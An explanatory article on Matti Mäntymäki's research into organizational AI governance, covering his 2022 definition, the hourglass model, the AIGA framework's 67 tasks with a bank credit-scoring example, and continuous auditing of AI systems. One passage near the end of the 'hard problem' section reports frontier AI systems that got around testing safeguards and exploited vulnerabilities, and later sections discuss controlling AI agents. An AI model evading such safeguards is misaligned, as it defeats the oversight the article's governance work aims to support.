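# Matti Mäntymäki on organizational AI governance: the definition, the hourglass model and the auditing of AI systems

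## What Mäntymäki means by organizational AI governance

Organizational AI governance is the set of rules, practices, processes and technical tools by which a company or public body keeps its use of artificial intelligence in line with its own aims, the law and the ethical principles it follows. Matti Mäntymäki, Professor of Information Systems Science at the University of Turku in Finland, has worked on the subject since 2020 with colleagues from economics, computing and law. Information systems science is the study of how organizations acquire, run and benefit from computer systems. In keeping with that focus, the group mostly asks who in an organization decides what, and by which procedure.

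Mäntymäki earned his doctorate at Turku and holds the title of docent at the University of Oulu. According to his University of Turku profile, he began by surveying individual technology users, drawing on social psychology, and later took up qualitative research and began studying organizations. He still studies social media and cryptocurrency communities.

Most of the AI work comes from the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing project (AIGA), which Mäntymäki led. Its main funder was Business Finland, the Finnish government's innovation funding agency. The University of Turku's project page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, puts the total budget at about 4.25 million euros, while the funding announcement, *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, gives about 4.5 million. Both describe a two-year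 project, but the University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing* gives its dates as August 2020 to the end of 2022. Every list of partners includes the universities of Turku and Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration, DAIN Studios, Siili Solutions and Solita. OP Financial Group, a large Finnish bank and insurer, had joined by April 2022. The partners aimed to develop governance practices together and find out how to sell such practices as products and services. The Turku team later joined EUSAir, a European project on supervised test settings for AI systems. EUSAir's *University of Turku (UTU)* lists the team as an affiliated partner working on legal requirements.

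When the project began, there were many ethical principles for AI but far fewer ways of carrying them out. Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues (2023) put the number of guidelines and policy documents at more than 80 in *AI governance*, a review of the research literature. A principle such as fairness sets a goal, but a bank that wants a fair loan model still has to decide which groups of applicants to compare, how large a difference between them is too large, who runs the comparison, and who can switch the model off if it fails. Mäntymäki said in the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us* (2022) that Finnish organizations generally wanted to act responsibly, and that his team offered tools for putting those intentions into practice. By then the researchers had tried some of the tools with OP and the Tax Administration.

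### The 2022 definition

In *Defining organizational AI governance* (2022), Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues noted that few researchers had explicitly defined AI governance, and that most of those who had were thinking of whole societies. They defined organizational AI governance as a system of rules, practices, processes and technological tools meant to ensure that an organization's use of AI fits its strategies, objectives and values, complies with the law, and meets the "principles of ethical AI followed by the organization".

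The word "system" matters here because Mäntymäki and colleagues want the parts to interlock and serve one purpose. Those parts can include standing bodies such as an ethical review board. The parts can also support each other. For example, the article pairs bias testing with participatory design, which brings the people an AI system will affect into the design work, and those people may well know which groups the bias test should compare. A company with an ethics code in one department and a bias-testing program in another, but no connection between them, would have some of the elements of governance without having the system.

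Mäntymäki and his co-authors treat all four elements as ways of keeping behavior within acceptable bounds, and they do not try to say where a practice ends and a process begins. Their definition adds technological tools, which earlier definitions left out. These are software that helps people govern AI, such as programs that detect bias, explain a model's output or limit the data it collects.

"Use" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers everything from defining a system's purpose, through design and maintenance, to disposal. Both a firm that builds AI and a town council that buys a finished product are therefore using it. Governance also continues after a system is approved at launch, for as long as the system exists.

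An organization's objectives and ethical principles can conflict with each other and with the law. Mika Viljanen, a legal scholar and co-author of the definition, gave an example in the University of Turku's 2022 article. A system that people can understand might detect 90 percent of cases of a condition, while an unintelligible one detects 98 percent. A hospital committed to explainable AI would then miss more diagnoses than it would with the other system. Mäntymäki and colleagues say that organizations should weigh such trade-offs carefully, but they offer no order of priority and leave the decision to management.

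The definition draws openly on earlier work, most closely a 2020 paper by Schneider, Abraham and Meske on AI governance for businesses. That paper supplied the rules, practices and processes and the idea that AI should serve an organization's strategies and objectives. Schneider and his co-authors required nothing more, so under their definition a recommendation engine that raised sales by exploiting compulsive gamblers could count as well governed, as long as it advanced the strategy. Mäntymäki and his colleagues kept strategic fit as a necessary condition and added legal and ethical requirements.

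In 2018, Winfield and Jirotka, writing on robotics and AI, defined "ethical governance" as processes, procedures, cultures and values that aim at the highest standards of behavior. Mäntymäki and his co-authors found the list of means useful but the aim too vague to direct anyone's work. Butcher and Beridze's 2019 survey of global AI governance used the broadest definition, counting any tool, solution or lever that influences how AI develops, from legislation to technology companies' self-regulation. That breadth suits a survey but gives little help to a manager who needs to know what to do about one system. Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote about companies, but mainly giants such as Alphabet and Amazon. The 2022 definition also covers smaller organizations that use AI but have no say over how the technology develops.

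*Defining organizational AI governance* (2022) proposes a definition and contains no new data. The journal published it as an opinion paper, and the University of Turku classes it as non-refereed. Its value therefore depends on how well the definition sorts cases.

### Inside corporate and IT governance, partly inside data governance

Organizations of any size already have several kinds of governance. Mäntymäki and colleagues devoted much of their article to where AI governance belongs among them, because they think it should build on existing arrangements and avoid duplicating them.

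Corporate governance is the broadest of these arrangements. It covers how managers answer to owners and how the organization answers to the people it affects. Because it applies to everything the organization does, it includes all of AI governance. It also already includes codes of conduct that go further than the law, and ethical principles for AI can naturally be added to them.

IT governance defines who may make decisions about computer systems and who is accountable for the results. Mäntymäki and his co-authors treat AI governance as a subset of IT governance because AI runs as software, either on its own or inside larger information systems. They also borrow three questions from IT research: what to govern, whom to hold accountable, and which mechanisms to use.

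Data governance overlaps only partly with AI governance. It treats data as a business asset, assigns the right to make decisions about that data, sets standards and monitors compliance. Much of this applies directly to AI systems because their inputs and outputs are data, but it usually doesn't cover the models and algorithms in between. A lender can keep impeccable records and still train a model that treats applicants differently because of the language they speak. Mäntymäki and his co-authors therefore consider good data governance necessary but not sufficient for governing AI.

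Mäntymäki and colleagues argue that AI, though a kind of IT, needs tools of its own because AI systems learn and change. A check suited to a fixed program may miss what such a system later becomes. In a summary also titled *Defining organizational AI governance*, Mäntymäki (2022) added scale and autonomy to the reasons. On scale, he told the University of Turku that a system can make a million decisions practically as fast as one, whereas people decide slowly and their mistakes pose less of a systemic risk. Mäntymäki and colleagues accept that IT governance may absorb AI governance altogether once the field matures.

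The nesting is likely to be less tidy in practice. A year later, Birkstedt and colleagues, three of whom had also written the definition, observed that ethics guidelines and broad impact assessments set AI governance apart from traditional IT governance, and described it as a complement to IT governance. This is compatible with the nesting, but it fits the ethical part of the definition better. A head of IT can usually decide which software the company runs, but someone more senior should decide whether the company scores job applicants at all.

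### An organization with weak principles

The ethical part of the definition refers only to principles that the organization itself follows. A debt collector whose only published principle is that its AI should be innovative could meet its ethical principles in full. It could also have interlocking rules and tools, cover every stage of each system's life, and pursue its strategy faithfully. The word "followed" may weaken the definition further. If it means principles that the company acts on, the definition doesn't cover a good principle that the company announces but ignores.

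The legal clause partly fixes this, as a Finnish case described by the University of Turku shows. In 2015 a credit company refused a man a loan. Its AI-based method weighed native language and gender, among other things, and he would have received the credit had he been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He complained, and in 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the method. The company's own principles, whatever they were, had no bearing on the outcome. Under the 2022 definition, its governance failed because its use of AI did not meet legal requirements.

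But the same case shows the limits of the legal clause. Three years passed between the refusal and the ban, and the tribunal acted because one applicant complained. The law also has to cover the conduct in question, and Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, describe a "pacing problem", in which innovation outruns the capacity to regulate it. The clause requires more as legislators act, and the EU AI Act of 2024 added a good deal for organizations in Europe. But a company with weak principles in a country with little AI law can still satisfy the whole definition with little effort, because the minimum set by the legal clause depends on the place and the year.

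There is a reasonable defence for leaving the right principles out of the definition. Mäntymäki and his co-authors would have had to say which principles those were, and "the highest standards" is the sort of answer they had just criticized as vague. Their definition works for both a tax office and a games company. The drawback is that "well governed" on this definition does not mean "ethical", and readers who treat the terms as equivalent will misjudge some organizations.

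The abstract of the review by Birkstedt and colleagues gives a different working definition from the body of the article, which repeats the 2022 wording. The abstract's version omits technological tools, adds requirements set by stakeholders, and refers to ethical principles without limiting them to those the organization follows. The last two changes would close much of the gap, since customers, employees or investors could then hold the debt collector to something other than its own slogan. The article does not explain the difference, which may just be loose drafting.

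Other papers set a different standard for governance. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) uses a simpler definition, the ability to direct, manage and monitor an organization's AI activities, and treats trustworthy AI as the ultimate goal of that ability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines governance of the most advanced systems by whether it results in safety, security and reliability. That definition doesn't excuse a developer with poor principles, because the test is what its systems do. But it covers far fewer organizations, and a lender's discriminatory model could still be secure and reliable.

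The most recent alternative definition, which builds partly on the Turku work, comes from *Strategic Embedding of Responsible AI* (Tomminen, Leppäniemi and colleagues, 2026). They define responsible AI governance as the structures, processes and practices by which organizations guide, monitor and control the responsible use of AI, where "responsible" includes alignment with the values of both society and the organization. They complain that research on responsible AI tends to treat governance as a matter of compliance, risk or ethical oversight, separate from business strategy. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2022 definition, which mentions strategy first.

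Tomminen and colleagues interviewed 44 senior professionals, including chief executives, AI directors and heads of marketing, between February and December 2025. One director said that outside partners made AI more difficult to manage because parts of the process took place elsewhere. This raises a harder problem for the 2022 definition, which is written for a single organization, because it is unclear how far one company's rules can govern a supplier's model. Tomminen and colleagues also report that their interviewees treated responsibility as part of how they designed work, and not only as compliance. That finding deserves more caution, because senior people describing their own companies have every reason to say so.

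### What the literature contained

Birkstedt and colleagues reviewed research on governing AI inside organizations. They read the first 300 results of a Google Scholar search to collect search terms, checked the terms with two experts, and then searched three databases (Scopus, Web of Science and the ACM Digital Library) for articles from 2010 to 2021. They excluded medicine as too specific to its sector. The searches returned 1,071 articles, of which 82 passed screening. Following citations backward and forward from those 82 added 15 more. Two of them then scored the 97 articles for quality, with a pass mark of five out of ten, and kept 68. Agreement between the two scorers was good, at 0.65 for selection and 0.71 for quality, where 1 is complete agreement.

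Of the 68 studies, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and three were empirical. The field Mäntymäki's group was working in therefore consisted almost entirely of arguments about what organizations should do, with hardly any observation of actual practice. The oldest study dated from 2017, and half of the studies had lead authors in the United Kingdom or the United States.

The reviewers sorted the material into four themes:

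- technology, meaning data, algorithms and whole AI systems, with opacity and bias as the main worries
- stakeholders and context, from developers and managers to regulators, auditors and the media
- regulation, both binding law and softer instruments such as standards and ethical guidelines
- processes, chiefly human oversight, auditing and the assessment of risks and impacts

They also found four gaps, where researchers had named the issues but knew little about them from experience. First, few studies showed how organizations put AI governance into effect. Second, few paid attention to culture, politics or power differences between the parties. Third, nobody knew whether ethical principles worked. Many of the principles came from medical ethics, and the review cites Mittelstadt's objection that AI development lacks medicine's professional history, its duties of care toward the client and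 its proven methods for turning guidelines into practice. Fourth, AI governance processes had nothing comparable to COBIT, a widely used framework for IT governance.

As one remedy, Birkstedt and colleagues propose that organizations set up an AI oversight unit. Like the data protection officer under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it would oversee governance processes, give advice, start staff training and serve as the first contact for problems. They warn that review boards of this kind can be opaque and unrepresentative, and that the unit would not replace senior management's commitment.

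The review's method partly explains some of its findings. The reviewers were surprised to see so little about IT governance in their sample, but they acknowledge that they chose search terms from AI and ethics and none from IT governance. One of the five quality criteria rewarded citations, which favors older papers in a field barely five years old. The reviewers also remark that their four themes match the parts of the 2022 definition strikingly well. Three of the four reviewers had helped write that definition, so the match is weak evidence that it divides the subject correctly. The count of empirical studies is more reliable and is the most important result for judging the group's later proposals.

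### The "easy" and "hard" problems

Organizational AI governance leaves out much of what people fear or hope from AI, so Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2023), in *Discerning Between the "easy" and "Hard" Problems of AI Governance*, divide the subject into an "easy" and a "hard" problem. The "easy" problem is how to align an organization's design, development and use of AI with laws, values and norms. These come from legislation, ethics guidelines and the surrounding society, a wider source than the organization's own principles in the 2022 definition. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki hold that organizations can solve this problem provisionally with mechanisms for governing data, algorithms and the systems that contain them.

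The "hard" problem concerns AI as a general-purpose technology that changes organizations and societies throughout. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki regard it as a continuing effort to make sense of social and technical change, with no final solution, and they caution that partial solutions may create new issues. They still see good reason to work on the easy problem, because organizations can tackle bias, harm and lack of transparency now. They also argue that responsible practice within organizations sets off virtuous cycles instead of vicious ones, which helps with the hard problem too.

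If the hard problem has no solution, solving the easy one can at most help a society think about the hard one under better conditions. It plausibly does so for harms that add up from many separate misuses. Regulators can learn from organizations that test and document their systems, and a country with fewer scandals like the Finnish credit case can argue about AI more calmly.

For other harms the inference is weak. Even if every employer in a country screened applicants lawfully and without bias, the number of entry-level jobs could shrink without any employer's governance having failed. Responsible practice might even speed up this change, because people adopt what they trust. AIGA aimed to build public trust in algorithmic decisions and a market for responsible AI. Whether faster adoption makes the cycle virtuous depends on how it affects society, so the hard problem remains.

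Some parts of the hard problem are also beyond any user's control. A bank or a tax office can govern its own use of a frontier AI model with great care and still have no influence on whether the developer can control the next one. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an international appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to capable systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined.

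## The hourglass model and its 67 tasks

The Turku group's main practical proposal for the "easy" problem is the hourglass model, which shows how outside requirements pass through an organization into its AI systems. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) present the model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, together with the AIGA framework, a list of 67 governance tasks. These tasks are the work of pursuing the governance aims set out in the 2022 definition, and most are assigned to a specific role.

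### Three layers

Other researchers had already divided AI governance into layers, such as Gasser and Almeida's legal, ethical and technical layers. Mäntymäki and colleagues put the AI system at the bottom because it is the concrete thing that people govern. The organization that uses the system is in the middle, and the organization's surroundings are at the top.

The top layer, the environment, holds demands that an organization cannot directly control. Mäntymäki and colleagues sort these roughly from most to least binding:

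- **Binding law.** The EU AI Act was still a proposal when they wrote, but data protection law and other rules already applied to many AI systems. They tell organizations to map the rules that matter for each system and use.
- **Voluntary principles and guidelines.** A 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found these converging on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. A company that tries to follow them still meets vague and sometimes contradictory advice.
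- **Stakeholder pressure.** The Turku researchers found no studies of how much the public knew about AI governance, and they judged investors' awareness to be limited.

In the middle layer, management is responsible for strategic alignment and value alignment. Strategic alignment means deciding what the organization wants from AI, fitting that to its other strategies, and providing the resources and training. Value alignment means stating which values and ethical principles the organization follows and considering how its systems affect people. It also means declaring a risk tolerance, the level of legal, reputational and other risk that management accepts. Mäntymäki and colleagues want management to state this tolerance explicitly because ethical questions seldom have clear answers. For example, a shop that tracks its customers to shorten the queues becomes more efficient but reduces their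 privacy, and its staff need to know how much tracking is acceptable.

The bottom layer is the AI system and the everyday work of governing it. Designers and developers do much of this work.

Requirements mostly move downward. Managers turn a law or a principle into policy, and developers build the policy into a system. In the hourglass image, the requirements are the sand, and the narrow neck is the organization's work in translating them.

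Some legal requirements, such as a duty to document an AI system, apply to the system directly without management translating them first, so the model has an arrow from the environment straight to the bottom layer. Information also travels upward. The people running the systems report on them so that management can keep an overview, and the organization talks to regulators and stakeholders, hoping to influence what they demand next. The hourglass is an awkward image for these links because sand moves only downward and through the neck. Mäntymäki and colleagues call their account of the links between layers an "initial sketch" and leave the details to later research.

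### Eight components and three roles

The AIGA framework fills in the bottom layer.

| Component | Tasks | Number | What the tasks cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | T1–T16 | 16 | Register, purpose, users, performance targets, approval, monitoring |
| Algorithms | T17–T30 | 14 | Much the same steps for each algorithm inside a system |
| Data operations | T31–T39 | 9 | Sources, hidden assumptions in the data, quality |
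| Risk and impacts | T40–T48 | 9 | Harm, rights and discrimination, and ways to reduce them |
| Transparency, explainability and contestability | T49–T53 | 5 | What people may know about a decision and how they can challenge it |
| Accountability and ownership | T54–T56 | 3 | The three roles |
| Development and operations | T57–T59 | 3 | Workflows, sign-offs, links to other governance |
| Compliance | T60–T67 | 8 | Finding the relevant law, checking against it, following changes |

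The article's summary table omits the task of approving an AI system and gives that task's number, T13, to version control. The appendix has the complete list of tasks.

Six of the components follow a similar sequence of tasks. For data, the organization chooses quality measures (T35), designs the monitoring (T36) and the regular reviews (T37), and then carries both out (T38 and T39). Monitoring compares the chosen measures with alarm thresholds. The reviews, which Mäntymäki and colleagues call health checks, are broader. In a health check of an AI system, people reassess its purpose, users and surroundings, and whether the monitoring still works.

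The tasks follow the order of a system life cycle that an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2019. The appendix lists 23 tasks under planning and design, 17 under building the system or preparing its data, 13 under verification and validation, and 14 under operation and monitoring. More than half of the tasks come before formal testing. One reason is that a lawyer who finds a legal obstacle at the planning stage saves the organization the cost of building something it cannot use.

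The Head of AI (T54) oversees all of the organization's AI, sets up its procedures and connects AI governance with other governance. The AI System Owner (T55) is responsible for one system from design to retirement, and most of the tasks fall to this role. The Algorithm Owner (T56) is responsible for one algorithm, which may be part of several systems. All three need enough knowledge to weigh risk against reward, and those responsible need the authority and resources to act. The three roles are functions, so a small company could presumably give one person more than one.

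### An illustration: a bank's credit-scoring system

A hypothetical bank that wants software to score loan applicants can illustrate how the tasks fit together. The example is realistic, since financial companies had already deployed systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, according to *The use of artificial intelligence by financial sector actors* (2025), a survey by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

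The bank enters the planned system in its repository (T1), a register of every AI system it is developing, is using or has retired, with an identifier and documents for each. The Head of AI then judges whether the system can fit the bank's values and risk tolerance (T2), and makes sure it has an AI System Owner. Suppose management has said it will accept somewhat less accurate scores if staff can explain every refusal. The bank would then drop a design that nobody can explain at this stage, before spending much on it.

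The owner next arranges an assessment of possible harms (T40). Wrong refusals are an obvious harm, but the assessment also covers effects on society, including the distribution of wealth, so the bank should consider whether the scores would shift credit away from poorer districts. The bank's ethics advisers take part because individuals could be harmed. Because the system is also likely to affect applicants' rights, the bank needs a fuller review of health, safety and fundamental rights, with legal advice (T42).

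For the non-discrimination check (T43), the bank's lawyers and analysts look for groups that the system treats less favorably without a lawful justification. Applicants may face discrimination based on native language even if the data omits it, because a model may infer it from an applicant's address. Under the Finnish law that the appendix describes, a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate. The analysts may therefore need to run real-world data through the system and examine the resulting scores.

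Before approval, the legal department documents a compliance assessment (T65). The AI System Owner "must" ensure this is done, whereas elsewhere the wording for role-holders is "should". The owner then reads all the documentation, checks that the system meets its targets and has acceptable impacts, and approves it for use (T13).

That puts a lot of trust in one person, who has overseen the development and now decides whether the result is good enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists separation of duties, under which no single person can both initiate and approve a consequential action, among the controls organizations have long used. A bank would be wise to require a second signature from the Head of AI or a risk committee.

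Suppose that a year later, monitoring (T15) shows far more defaults than the system predicted, and the error passes the alarm threshold the bank set in advance (T10). The AI System Owner should then start "appropriate measures" to correct the breach or bring the system back in line with the bank's values and risk tolerance. T15 sets no deadline and does not require anyone to suspend the system or tell the applicants, so the bank has to write such rules into its own workflows.

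If the owner has the model retrained, the new version goes back for approval (T13). It also needs another compliance assessment if it is materially different (T65), and a new harm assessment if the design has changed fundamentally (T40).

### Trials and applications

Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with the AIGA project's industry partners, tested it with one large Finnish financial company, and compared each element with the AI Act proposal of the time. They do not name the company, describe the test, or report any measured outcomes, such as fewer discriminatory decisions or faster correction of errors. The test therefore suggests at most that a company can work with the model.

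OP, the bank that joined the AIGA project, has published an account of its use of the framework. In 2022 OP and the consultancy Solita, with help from the data specialist Functos, turned the framework into an assessment model with eight similar categories. Solita then assessed the OP mobile app's budgeting tool, which sorts customers' payments into categories such as rent and groceries. The results in OP's *My financial balance* cover 21 requirements, compared with the 67 tasks.

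Solita thought well of the tool's development and governance but found that customers had no public information about the principles and limits of data use. OP published the report partly to fill that gap. Solita also recommended that developers consider a structured assessment of the risks from algorithmic components, including discrimination. On its page *Artificial intelligence transparency reports*, OP calls the model its key tool for evaluating responsible use of data and AI. Applying the model to the budgeting tool produced real findings, but it was an easy case because the tool was not a high-risk system and Solita had helped write the model.

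Burns, Edelberg and colleagues (2025), who are outside the AIGA team, considered the framework for a harder case in *AI Governance: Achieving EU AI Act Compliance in the Dynamo Project*. They wanted DYNAMO to comply with the AI Act. The EU-funded project develops AI tools to help healthcare, energy and shipping organizations withstand cyberattacks and other disruptions. The researchers had planned to build their own governance structure until they came across AIGA's. For their desk research, they read the AIGA team's publications and official guidance on the Act.

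Burns and colleagues concluded that the task list gives "excellent guidance" on compliance, and that DYNAMO's developers could still build the tasks into their work. But each sector needs its own algorithms, each of which needs its own assessment, and some algorithms did not exist yet. They expected to do most of the governance "on the fly".

Their paper is a work in progress. They had not yet tried the tasks on the platform, and they did not match the 67 tasks with the Act article by article. They attributed the good fit to the attention AIGA's researchers had paid to the draft law, and those researchers describe their own method the same way. The study is therefore an outside opinion that the list looks usable, and it doesn't establish whether an organization that completed every task would comply with the Act.

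### Values and risk tolerance set from within

Mäntymäki and colleagues call the framework "value-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't prioritize any particular ethical position. In practice, the organization's own position takes priority. Of the 67 tasks, 44 refer to risk tolerance, usually together with the organization's values. A payday lender whose managers don't mind complaints could set loose targets, find that its system meets them, and record that the system passed its health check. The 2022 definition has the same weakness.

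There are good reasons not to leave such judgments entirely to the organization. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* draws on research into corporate self-regulation to argue that companies lack independence, seldom represent anyone beyond their economic stakeholders, and have routines that can filter out the information about risk that regulators want them to find. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, add that organizations score the likelihood and impact of AI risks largely by subjective judgment.

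*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced models, defines risk tolerance as the risk that society is willing to accept. It recommends that developers consult the public and seek regulators' guidance when they set this tolerance.

Other general frameworks also leave the level open, but that doesn't solve the problem. For example, the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

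A better reply is that some tasks do not mention risk tolerance, including the assessments of harm, fundamental rights and discrimination (T40, T42 and T43) and seven of the eight compliance tasks. The payday lender therefore has to examine the harm to its borrowers and obey the law, whatever its own values are.

Examining a harm still doesn't oblige the lender to remove it. The plan for reducing impacts (T44) has to make the system acceptable and bring it into line with the organization's values and risk tolerance. Beyond what the law requires, the lender again decides how much harm is too much, and no task requires it to publish that limit or discuss it with borrowers. An organization could easily add both steps. OP took a partial step in June 2022 when it interviewed customers about what they expected from its AI.

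### Systems that are hard to list and own

The tasks work best for systems and algorithms that people can list, describe and assign to an owner. Mäntymäki and colleagues knew that organizations buy algorithms from vendors, so they ask organizations to register algorithms and assign owners to them only "to the extent possible" (T17 and T56). If an organization cannot inspect an algorithm, it reviews the documents it has and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and lawful (T27).

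That is reasonable for a purchased product with one purpose, such as a fraud detector. A general-purpose language model is harder to handle because nobody can list all its uses in advance and employees can use one without approval. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of research reviews, calls this unapproved use "shadow AI" and describes traditional IT governance as poorly suited to such widespread technology.

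Another problem is that an AI System Owner should have enough authority to control the system, but an owner inside a bank cannot order the model's developer to change the model. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) hypothesizes more generally that committees and formal roles can multiply while an organization's control weakens. A partial solution is to register uses instead of models. A bank that summarizes complaints with a commercial language model can treat that use as an AI system, appoint an owner and test the summaries, even if it knows little about the model.

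The framework is even harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools and little supervision. Coremans (2026), in *Organizing for Autonomy*, a master's thesis from Mäntymäki's school, interviewed eight experts and concluded that agents shift governance from advance approval toward continuous control. Interviews in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) support a similar conclusion. Agents work across departments, which makes responsibility harder to assign, and they produce too many events for a separate governance team to handle each one, so the departments that use them would have to take on part of the oversight.

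In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. They found that some companies had let staff create thousands of agents without comparable governance. An agent usually runs with its creator's access rights, so if an employee who is allowed to see patient records shares an agent with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can reach the records through it. A bank or hospital using the AIGA repository could easily miss this leak. It would record the agent's intended users and the AI systems it should interact with (T4 and T5), but the leak comes from inherited permissions.

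Even so, almost all the practitioners wanted to begin with an inventory of agents and their owners. This is T1 with added columns for permissions, degree of autonomy and connections to other agents. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and that is a reason for some caution about their enthusiasm for inventories. But a company cannot switch off an agent it doesn't know it has, so the practitioners' reasoning is sound.

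The speed of agents is a harder problem than listing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that organizations can extend familiar controls, such as minimal permissions and audit trails, to agents. But agents can fail faster than a person can step in, and many copies of one agent share the same flaw. An owner who reads an alarm and then looks for appropriate measures, as in T15, may be too late. In Elsayed and Jones's survey, 80.2 percent of the executives rated automated safeguards that block rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical. The AIGA framework would need similar safeguards.

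Adding more reviews could make matters worse. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) interviewed 17 leaders at a financial company they call FinCo. Its regional bodies reviewed low- and medium-risk AI proposals monthly, and a corporate body reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. A year later, innovation had "ground to a halt" and the policy was out of date. A company that put every small agent through all 67 tasks could have similar problems. Few of the tasks depend explicitly on a system's risk, so each organization has to decide which ones a harmless system can skip.

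## Three ways to audit AI systems

A register, an owner and an approval step show how an organization intends to govern its AI. An audit provides evidence that these mechanisms exist and work. In the bank from the previous section, the AI System Owner could record a health check that nobody carried out. An auditor would ask for the results, rerun some of the tests and report to someone other than the owner. The bank's board needs that evidence, as do applicants, regulators and shareholders who cannot look inside the bank.

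Internal auditors work for the organization and can use its data, code and documents, while external auditors often have only public information and the system's outputs. Mäntymäki and his colleagues have studied continuous audits, audits against ethical principles, and investors' assessments of companies.

### Auditing a system while it runs

Auditors traditionally check an organization at intervals, such as once a month. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) argue that periodic checks suit AI badly, because a system that learns may comply with a rule on the day of the audit and break it later. This mainly affects systems that keep adapting, and Minkkinen and his co-authors acknowledge that many AI models stay fairly static between updates. But even a static credit model can start to go wrong if a different kind of applicant begins to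 use it.

Accounting researchers Groomer and Murthy introduced continuous auditing in 1989 with a module that sat inside a database and checked transactions. Minkkinen and colleagues adapt the idea to AI. They define continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that continuously and automatically assesses whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards.

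The words "for auditors" help distinguish continuous auditing from the monitoring that an operator does anyway. In the AIGA framework, the AI System Owner arranges the monitoring and acts on the alarms. In a continuous audit, the alarms go to an auditor, who ideally neither built nor runs the system. The software could be identical in both cases. Minkkinen and his co-authors do not draw this contrast themselves, but they do suggest adapting the "three lines of defence", an established model that divides control between operational managers, risk managers and internal auditors.

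They expect continuous auditing to suit internal auditors better than external ones because it needs constant access to the system. Relying on internal auditors limits the audit's independence. For example, if the bank's internal auditors reported to the head of lending, their alarms would be little more credible than the owner's.

For example, the auditors might want to know whether the bank's credit-scoring system discriminates by native language, as in the Finnish credit case. They choose as their metric the difference in approval rates between Finnish and Swedish speakers with similar incomes and debts, and set a threshold of five percentage points. Every night a program calculates the difference over the previous 30 days. If the system approved 68 percent of the Swedish speakers and 61 percent of the Finnish speakers, the seven-point difference exceeds the threshold, and the program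 sends the auditors an alert with the relevant cases.

The alert does not prove discrimination, so somebody still has to read the cases. The seven-point difference could be chance if there were few applicants, or the comparison could have missed a lawful reason for it.

### Few tools qualified

Minkkinen and colleagues searched academic papers and other reports for tools and frameworks that could support such audits. They gave each one a point for every criterion it met:

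- it works in real time or nearly so
- it repeats the audit regularly
- it collects and evaluates data
- it runs automatically
- it applies criteria set in advance
- it serves to meet a legal requirement

A score of five or six counted as high suitability. About a fifth of the studies qualified, seven of 35 according to the article's text or eight of 38 according to its table of scores. Three studies scored six: a governance framework from Singapore's data protection commission, draft guidance from the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, and capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for checking conformity with the EU AI Act. Fairlearn, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, scored five.

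A fifth may be an overestimate. capAI consists of an internal review protocol, a summary data sheet and an external scorecard, which sounds more like a set of documents than a program running in real time. The six criteria also carry equal weight, although Minkkinen and his co-authors conclude that only automation, real-time operation and repetition distinguish continuous audits from ordinary ones. Only eight of the 38 studies in their table meet the repetition criterion, and two of the eight studies in the top group do not meet it.

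Auditors cannsimply apply financial auditing tools to AI systems. These tools follow business processes such as purchasing, where a program can match a purchase order with an invoice. When an AI system refuses a loan, there is no matching record that shows whether the refusal was fair.

### What an automated audit cannot measure

An automated audit checks only what someone has turned into a measurement. The bank's program can compare approval rates every night, but it cannot assess whether a refused applicant understood the explanation she received, or whether the bank should be using her shopping history at all. Developers may also adjust the model until the measured difference disappears, without fixing other unfairness.

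Minkkinen and colleagues accept part of this objection in their definition. They adapted an earlier definition of ethics-based auditing, which refers to "principles or norms", and deliberately left out the principles. In their view, people must turn a principle into norms and standards before a machine can audit it continuously. They also argue that automation can increase human oversight, because auditors who no longer process data by hand have time for questions that need interpretation. That is plausible if the bank keeps its auditors and gives them those questions. A bank that bought the software to employ fewer auditors would end up with less human oversight.

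The auditing software may itself be opaque, in which case it needs an audit too, and so does whatever audits it. To stop this regress, Minkkinen and his co-authors recommend keeping the auditing system simple and transparent, and they suggest certification as another possible remedy. This sensible advice favors checks like the nightly comparison, which a second auditor could verify with a spreadsheet, although simple checks also cover less.

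### Which principles auditors use

Ethics-based auditing is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organization behind it, meets stated ethical principles. In *Ethics-based AI auditing* (2024), Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki reviewed the research to find out what those principles were, what researchers meant by them, and whom the research was for.

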